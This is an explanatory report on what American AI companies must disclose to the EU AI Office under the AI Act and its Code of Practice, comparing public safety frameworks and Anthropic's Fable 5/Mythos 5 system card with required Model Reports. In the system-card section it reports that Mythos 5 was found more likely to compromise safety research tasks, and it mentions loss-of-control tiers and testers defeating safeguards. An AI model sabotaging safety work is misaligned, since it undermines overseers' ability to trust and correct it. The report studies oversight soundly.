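# What American AI companies tell the EU AI Office about their most advanced models

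## The EU's rules for advanced AI models and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as software that screens job applicants, and its rules are stricter for products that pose more risk. A separate chapter covers the models on which companies build these products. That chapter applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, including the large American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta.

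The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies. It relies heavily on papers that the companies write about their own models. Few of those papers are public. How much they add to what the companies publish on their websites depends first on what the companies must send.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission added one in its guidelines for providers. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can produce language, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters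 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large body of data takes about that many operations. Some models that meet these criteria may not count, and some that don't meet them may. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, paid or free, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to serve customers in the EU or if the use affects the rights of people there. A company that builds a product on another company's model does not become that model's provider by doing so, but it might if it modifies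 the model heavily. The Commission's rule of thumb for a heavy modification is one that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The Act places extra duties on providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it.

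Providers calculate the cumulative computing power themselves, and can do so from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture. If they trained the model on text that another model generated and that is not publicly accessible, they must include the computing power used to generate that text, but not the power used to train the other model.

The European Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and broadest stage of training) as one model. A release with a new name and version number may therefore legally be an old model. If the company first placed that model on the EU market before August 2025, the transitional period for older models may still apply to a release that comes out today. Whether it does can depend on technical details that the company has never published. So when a document seems to be missing for a well-known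 release, the company may not yet have been required to produce it.

### Notification, and a list that has not appeared

A company must tell the Commission about a model with systemic risk without waiting for the release. Under the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total compute before a large pre-training run begins, because they have to allocate the computing power in advance anyway. It can therefore receive a notification while the model is still in training and unknown to the public. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met, which for most models presumably means a compute estimate and little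 about risks or safeguards.

A provider can contest the classification in the same notification by arguing that its model, despite its training compute, is not among the most advanced. Good safeguards generally don't support this argument, because the classification depends on the risk the model presents without them. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, and they end only if and when the Commission accepts the argument. If a company does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model by other means, it can designate the model itself.

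Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. The article sets no deadline and allows for the protection of trade secrets, though the name of a model already on sale seems unlikely to be one. Without the list, outsiders cannot check whether any of the seven companies has notified the Commission of a particular model, unless the company or the Commission discloses this.

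Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April 2026 that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Two months earlier, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, had described an internal document in which the Commission made its work on the criteria for designating models a lower priority for 2026. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and designation is the way to cover models that the threshold misses. Delaying the criteria does not remove the power to designate, but it leaves the AI Office relying on the compute threshold.

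### What providers owe

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and show it to the AI Office "upon request". It must give separate information to businesses that want to build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they have systemic risk.

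Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

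Very little of this requires a provider to send the AI Office documents unprompted. The provider keeps the technical documentation until someone asks for it and publishes the training-data summary, and three of the four duties in Article 55 require it to act but not to report. As these articles are worded, a provider that never had a serious incident could comply without sending the AI Office anything after its first notification, until the AI Office made a request or wanted to know how the provider was complying.

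### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills most of that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the small number of companies whose models have systemic risk.

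This last chapter has signatories send documents to the AI Office regularly. One is the Safety and Security Framework, the company's standing account of how it manages systemic risk. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, a signatory gives the office the complete, unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, and does the same with every update. It also submits a Model Report for each model before release.

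Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can sign only some chapters or withdraw at any time. A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies, but it does not get a presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to treat it as compliant unless they could show otherwise. Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised European standards. The European Commission says that, for signatories, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". A company that promised a Model Report and did not send it would therefore be in trouble with the Commission, even though Articles 53 and 55 do not mention Model Reports.

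Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties and must show that they meet them in some other adequate way. The Commission expects them to report the measures they take and explain why these suffice, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Five of the seven American companies have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed any of it.

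### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that enter the EU market on or after that date. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

During the first year, the companies had legal duties that the AI Office could not compel them to meet. The Commission had said beforehand that it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It allowed companies some time for complex duties but expected them to meet simple ones, such as the notification, "without any further delay".

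This leniency reduced the information the AI Office received. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that companies could be more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official said some smaller providers had shared information readily, while larger ones had been hesitant to share even the training-data summary that the law requires them to publish. The official named no companies, so the remark cannot count against any one of the seven, but it is evidence that companies may not have provided everything due in the first year.

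The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before enforcement began. The amending law, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which is the delay that many headlines about the AI Act refer to. It did not change Articles 52, 53, 55 or 78. It also extended the AI Office's remit to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

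WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted in August that the AI Office still preferred to start enforcement with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges with a company's specialists, and would use formal powers, including fines, if these failed. But the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as the end of a "very cooperative" period. He is a partner at a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he saw that period from the companies' side.

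### Why most deliveries stay out of view

Article 53 ends with a reference to Article 78, the Act's rule on confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* has the full text. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, as well as public security and the conduct of inspections and investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with each other, issue warnings and share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

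*Recital 167* of the Act links confidentiality to a practical aim, "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. A similar case can be made about companies. A developer will put more into a report on, say, how testers got past its safeguards against biological weapons if it knows that the report will not be made public. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether the report was any good.

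Article 78 restricts what the authorities can disclose, but it does not stop a company from publishing its own framework or Model Report. Some of what the AI Office holds in confidence may therefore match public documents word for word. The fact that a company delivered a document may not be confidential, even if the contents are, but no rule obliges the AI Office to announce what it has received. Outsiders have to rely on company disclosures, officials' remarks and leaks to reporters. A lack of public information about a document is weak evidence of whether the AI Office received it, and a deadline in the Code shows only when the document was due.

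The AI Office has sources of information besides the providers. When enforcement began, it opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also treats information received through these channels as confidential.

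Providers send their regular submissions through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists these submissions as notifications, incident reports, frameworks, Model Reports and the explanations that companies outside the Code must provide. The regulator receives other information only when it acts. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), the Commission's new powers allow it to demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. In the table, "automatic" means that the provider must act without being asked.

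| Channel | Basis | What sets it off | Automatic or on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Article 52 | The provider knows that the model meets or will meet the condition; two weeks at most | Automatic |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code | The company confirms or updates its framework; five business days | Automatic, for signatories of the safety chapter |
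| Model Report | Code | The coming release of a model with systemic risk | Automatic, for signatories of the safety chapter |
| Explanation of other means of compliance | Article 53 and the Commission's guidelines | The provider has not signed the Code | Automatic |
| Technical documentation | Article 53 | The AI Office asks for it | On demand |
| Serious-incident report | Article 55 | A serious incident | Automatic |
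| Formal request for information | Article 91 | The Commission sends a request | On demand |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | The Commission decides to test the model | On demand |

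## Safety frameworks and model reports compared with what companies publish

Most of what a signatory tells the AI Office about risk goes into a Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company, and a Model Report, which covers a single model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the rules for both in its safety and security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the expert groups that drafted the chapter. All of the seven companies except Meta signed it, so they owe both documents.

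Companies also publish safety frameworks and system cards that cover much of the same ground as the documents they give the AI Office. Many did so before the Code existed. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. Much of the Code was therefore already common practice, at least on paper. If the AI Office learns more than the public does, it is mostly from details that companies leave out of the published versions.

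### What a framework must contain

Most of a framework depends on its systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires a company to define the tiers by measurable model capabilities and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines tiers for cyber offence. In the middle tier, a model removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. In the top tier, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

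For each tier, the framework must describe the safeguards the company would need once a model reached it. Companies must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For other risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

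The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It must leave a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must make it acceptable before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. The Code leaves each company to propose its own level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether the justification is sound.

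The framework must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. This is a duty to disclose, so a company could comply by writing that no government influences the decision. The answer might still show the AI Office whether an American agency can delay a release. OpenAI's public framework covers this only in part. It mentions that OpenAI may draw on feedback from the US government and the European Commission when identifying risks, and it allows for advice from outside experts on a proposed release, but it does not describe a process by which a government could affect the decision.

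Another item is how the company assigns responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The report came out in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, and includes a detailed checklist because this measure needed clarifying more than any other in its area. Frameworks from the first year may therefore be weak on this point even if the companies acted in good faith.

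A company must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before the model enters the EU market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days from that approval to give the AI Office access to the framework. Updates need a changelog that explains what changed and why.

At least once a year, and sooner if there are signs of trouble, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must record any breaches and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 does not mention this assessment, so as the Code is worded, the AI Office receives the updated framework, but the company can keep its record of breaches to itself until the Office asks for it.

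### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The framework must include a forecast that companies have obvious reasons not to publish. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. For example, a company whose best model is in the middle tier for cyber offence would have to estimate when it will have one in the top tier. Companies can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and how uncertain those assumptions are. They must also use their best efforts to collect evidence for these estimates while their models are on the market.

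A regulator could use forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive to line up specialist testers or warn national authorities in advance. The forecasts also reveal part of the company's research plans. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong forecast would presumably not count as a breach in itself. OpenAI's public framework sets out tiers but doesn't say when its models might reach them.

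The Code lets companies draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates that they produce with other providers, but a company can't submit a pooled forecast in place of its own estimate. The Signatory Taskforce discussed pooling forecasts on 27 March 2026. No joint forecast appears to have been published since, though a confidential one could exist. Pooling would hide any single company's plans, which might make companies more candid and might even allow the forecasts to be published. It would also hide which company is closest to the next tier, which is probably what the AI Office would most like to know. It is not known whether any company has sent the AI Office its own estimate.

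### The frameworks that companies publish

The clearest evidence of a fuller, unpublished framework comes from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) already had a public safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It calls the new document the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code, which implies that a longer version exists.

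The summary has tiers for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release. OpenAI may well be right, but the Code requires tiers for this risk. Either the full version contains tiers that the summary omits, or OpenAI has departed from the Code.

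The public also learns of changes later than the AI Office. OpenAI has committed to publishing material updates, with reasons, within 30 days. The AI Office should have them within five business days, so it could see them about three weeks earlier.

Anthropic also keeps two policies, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework meant to satisfy regulators. It introduced the compliance framework in December 2025 in response to a Californian law and "other regulatory requirements", which presumably include the Code. Anthropic said then that the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, the description on its Transparency Hub also included harmful manipulation, and so covered all four risks on the Code's list. Anthropic does not say there whether the AI Office has the public text or a longer one.

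Google has a single document, the Frontier Safety Framework, and Google DeepMind dates the current version, 3.1, to 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate compliance framework. But it finds the governance section thin, with nothing on who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the wording that Google may involve outside experts "as needed". The Code requires a description of how a company allocates responsibility, so version 3.1 alone seems to fall short. If Google has given the AI Office more than that, it has not published the rest.

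*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, suggests that a confidential version could add a lot to the frameworks companies publish. The study scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and they are not the Code's. Still, the study found many elements missing or vague, and it is hard to check whether a company has kept a vague commitment.

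### What a Model Report must contain

The Model Report applies the framework to one model. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what kinds of data, and how the model differs from the company's others. It also describes how people use the model or are likely to use it, including any use in building or testing other models. It lists the versions on sale or in use, and provides the principles the model should follow and its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

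Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders had any input. A regulator could later hold the company to these conditions. For example, if a company had written that its case depended on nobody stealing the model, it would have to revisit the case after a theft.

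Martino Lena argues that safety also depends on judgments that companies do not have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Measure 7.2 partly addresses this by covering the decision to proceed, but it does not require a company to explain why it stopped testing when it did. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must record their key decisions on risk but only have to produce that record on request.

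The longest part of the report is the evidence, under Measure 7.3. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how the company ran and scored each test. It must compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office wants them. Random samples matter because a company that picks its own examples can make the model look better or the test look harder than it was.

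The same measure covers safeguards against misuse, the limits of those safeguards, and security against theft. The company must specify which attackers its security should withstand and describe every protection it has in place. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how more advanced models may differ from the current ones. Measure 7.5 requires the company to report anything else that materially changes the general risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

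Measure 7.4 requires the company to attach any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publication. The company must also describe how much access and what resources the testers had, or arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly. The direct route seems valuable because testers have little reason to overstate their access. If the company used no outside evaluator, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one.

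All of this could require a very long document, but the company does not have to write a new one. It can refer to reports it has already given the AI Office, and it can provide the Model Report through a public link.

### Deadlines, updates and redactions

A company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market, and may do so as late as launch day. The Code does not give the Office a period to read the report and object, so the report is more a record of the company's decision than an application for approval.

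A company can also take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. In that case, it must provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. The test results and safeguard details can come after the launch.

OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro may have no Model Report yet, because they came out before August 2025 and fall under the transitional period for older models. The chairs of the chapter gave all three as examples of the models it concerns, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

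A company must update a report if it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's abilities. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the company must complete the update before the change reaches the market. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval. For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed", if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one the company has already assessed.

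OpenAI's public framework paraphrases this rule more loosely. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is necessary, and considers it unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. Its summary omits propensities (how a model tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use). If a model became more deceptive but not more capable, the Code would require an update, while OpenAI's summary would require one only if the change was serious enough to undermine the case for release. This could just be imprecise drafting, but if OpenAI follows its summary to the letter, the AI Office will receive fewer updates than the Code requires.

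The Code allows companies to redact a Model Report only where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. These laws need not be European, so an American company can rely on American ones. A wish to protect trade secrets is not enough. The required redactions are most likely to concern nuclear risk, since OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Measure 1.4, which covers frameworks, has no exception for national security laws, perhaps because a framework contains fewer technical details.

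### What has to be public

The Code also requires signatories to publish some information, but the requirement is weak. Under Measure 10.2, they must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out anything that is commercially sensitive or that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a Model Report only has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

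A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. If a company publicly relied on this exemption with a reference model that didn't predate the Code, outsiders could infer that the AI Office had received that model's report.

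American state law requires companies to publish more than Measure 10.2 does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote that the law also requires the kind of transparency the company had practised voluntarily with its system cards, so that companies could not quietly drop it later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 article by The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

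A company can write one framework for both the EU and California. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a sample framework and marked which parts derive from SB 53. OpenAI's public framework also covers both. In it, OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's "Transparency Report" as the same kind of document and says it publishes details in system cards. It doesn't explain whether the AI Office gets a longer report than the public does. The loose wording of Measure 10.2 now matters less for American companies' frameworks, because the companies have to publish a version at home anyway.

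### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card beside the Model Report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, which makes it a good test of how much a Model Report can add. The two are configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general release on 9 June 2026, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and went only to vetted partners. The card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider in the European Economic Area. If the general release included the EU, as it presumably did, a Model Report was due that day, or around the end of June if Anthropic used the full delay. The Code counts a version with fewer safeguards as part of the same model, so the report would have to cover Mythos 5's abilities even if no European customer could use it.

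The Model Report is not public, so the table compares the card with what the Code requires, not with anything Anthropic is known to have sent. "Owed only to Brussels" means the card has no equivalent, and "partly public" means the card has a summary or a selection.

| Required in the Model Report | In the public system card | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training method and data (7.1) | General types of training data and a short account of training; no architecture | Partly public |
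| Past and expected use, including in AI development (7.1) | Four examples of internal use, and measures of how far the model speeds up research | Partly public |
| Versions and how their safeguards differ (7.1) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with the differences explained | Public |
| Principles for the model's behaviour, and its system prompt (7.1) | A reference to Claude's constitution; Anthropic publishes system prompts elsewhere | Public |
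| Why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins (7.2) | Reasoning and a conclusion for each main risk | Partly public |
| Conditions under which that case would fail (7.2) | No section on this | Owed only to Brussels |
| How the company decided to proceed (7.2) | The internal steps, and the official who makes the final risk determination | Partly public |
| All relevant test results and methods (7.3) | Many results, at length | Partly public |
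| Five random samples from each relevant test (7.3) | Examples that Anthropic selected | Owed only to Brussels |
| Safeguards against misuse and their limits (7.3) | Filters for dangerous topics, and attempts to break them | Partly public |
| Security goal and every protection against theft (7.3) | The name of the security standard and a frank remark on its limits | Partly public |
| Development plans for the next six months (7.3) | No section on this | Owed only to Brussels |
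| Reports by outside evaluators (7.4) | Summaries of their findings | Partly public |
| Changes to the wider risk landscape (7.5) | Capability trends, and how readable the model's reasoning is | Partly public |

The card is frank for a document that competitors and journalists can read. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not reach its higher tier for biological and chemical weapons, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. In one exercise, biologists paired with AI specialists used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. The pairs had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic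 also wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker that tried hard could have a significant chance of using the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

The AI Office could learn that the model is close to a dangerous threshold without a confidential report, so a Model Report would be more useful for checking Anthropic's reasoning. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depend on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that are not publicly available. Random samples and a full account of the methods would let the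 AI Office check whether Anthropic interprets the scores correctly, though it still could not rerun the tests.

Simula's other main criticism is about how the card presents its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card reports this, but under a headline that, in Simula's view, makes the model look better than the evidence does. A careful reader with enough time can catch this kind of problem, and confidential access adds little.

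The remaining differences are in technical details and forward-looking information. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. The Model Report must describe the architecture and training, though only at a high level. The card also lacks the report's plans for the next six months and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

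Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card, with a public changelog, to reflect a change to a safeguard that limits the model's help with building rival AI models. According to Simula, the original safeguard reduced performance on some tasks without notifying users. The new version sends affected requests to a weaker model, and the apps notify the user. The Code would have required a new Model Report only if the change had undermined the case that the risks were acceptable, which seems unlikely.

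The gap is probably wider for companies other than Anthropic. Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about how its model compares with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. A Model Report that meets the Code's requirements would therefore add more to a less detailed model card. But a company that publishes little may also be reluctant to tell the AI Office much.

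### What the AI Office is known to have received

There is little direct evidence that companies have sent their frameworks or Model Reports to the AI Office. OpenAI's account of its framework describes the public version as a summary, so the AI Office probably has the full version, but OpenAI does not state that it sent one. The same account describes Model Reports as regular practice, also without mentioning that any were sent. In late July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, links to the public framework, system cards and training-data summaries and offers a form for requesting model documentation, but it does not list submissions to the AI Office.

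Anthropic's Transparency Hub mentions system cards, both safety frameworks, and Risk Reports every three to six months on the risks of all its models together. Google's safety page links to its framework, safety reports and model cards. These documents are for the public, and neither page appears to list a date on which the company sent anything to the AI Office. The lack of dates proves little, but publishing the date of a Model Report would take almost no effort, and a company that had met every deadline would have some reason to do so.

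The best evidence that the AI Office received documents is an October 2026 report by the broadcaster Euronews on the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, the Office sent the requests after judging that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also relies on Euronews, so it does not independently confirm the account.

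If the report is right, the AI Office had at least some papers from both companies, though they may not have been Model Reports. "Voluntarily disclosed" could refer to submissions under the Code, which is voluntary, or to answers the companies gave informally after the incidents that prompted the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. A complete Model Report should contain a good deal about the first two, so the requests make it somewhat more likely that the reports were incomplete or out of date. But the Office may also have wanted details that no Model Report has to include.

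The Commission has confirmed receiving one specific document, an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission is not known to have confirmed receiving a framework or a Model Report from any of the companies.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many AI Office officials work on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit's size limits how many specialists could be reading Model Reports, but it doesn't show how many reports the Office has. No official count of frameworks or Model Reports has surfaced, nor has any access-to-documents request for one.

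## Model documentation and training-data summaries

The Code's transparency chapter covers basic facts about a model, such as its size, what the company trained it on and how much electricity the training used, while Frameworks and Model Reports cover risk. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani chaired the group that drafted the chapter. Signatories commit to writing this documentation for each model, giving it to those entitled to it, and protecting it against errors and tampering.

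xAI and Meta have not signed this chapter, but Article 53 requires them to document their models too. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's guide, the legal minimum includes a model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, and the reasons for key choices in training.

### What the form asks for

Signatories can document a model in any format, but most will probably use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the Code. Each field has boxes that show who may receive the answer: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model.

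| Fields | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Type of architecture, main design choices, parameter count to two significant figures | The same, but only a range for the parameter count | Type of architecture and the range |
| Release and licence | Release dates, distribution channels, link to the licence | The same | Release dates, the channels open to them, type of licence |
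| Training process | Stages and methods, and the reasons for key choices | The same | Nothing |
| Data sources | Types and origins of data, how the company obtained and cleaned it, checks for illegal content and bias, amount to two significant figures | The same, but the amount to one significant figure | Types, origins and cleaning methods |
| Computing power | Operations to two significant figures, training time in days and in chip-days | Order of magnitude, and a range for the training time | Nothing |
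| Energy | Electricity used for training, and the computation needed for a sample task | The same | Nothing |

The form suggests short answers, such as 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The recommended lengths of all the fields for the AI Office add up to about 2,700 words. The AI Office would gain mostly numbers. A company can leave out the energy figure if it can't estimate it because its hardware or cloud supplier hasn't provided critical information, but it must then describe what is missing. A company that rents its computing power might be able to use this exception, but Google could hardly do so because it runs its own data centres.

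The form gives companies that build on a model less information than the law seems to require. The European Commission's *Annex 12*, the Act's list of what they should receive, includes the number of parameters. The form gives them only one of eight ranges, the highest being anything above a trillion, so they may learn very little about the size of the largest models.

### The on-request rule

A signatory must have the documentation ready when it places a model on the EU market and keep it up to date. It must also keep old versions until ten years after the model enters the market. But it doesn't have to send any of this to the AI Office until the Office asks.

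The company should give business customers their part of the form without waiting for a request, and if they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, it must normally answer within 14 days. The AI Office has to ask, and it sets a deadline in each request. The request must also state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's work at that time. This seems to rule out a standing request for every completed form, which would have been the easiest way for the Office to survey the whole industry.

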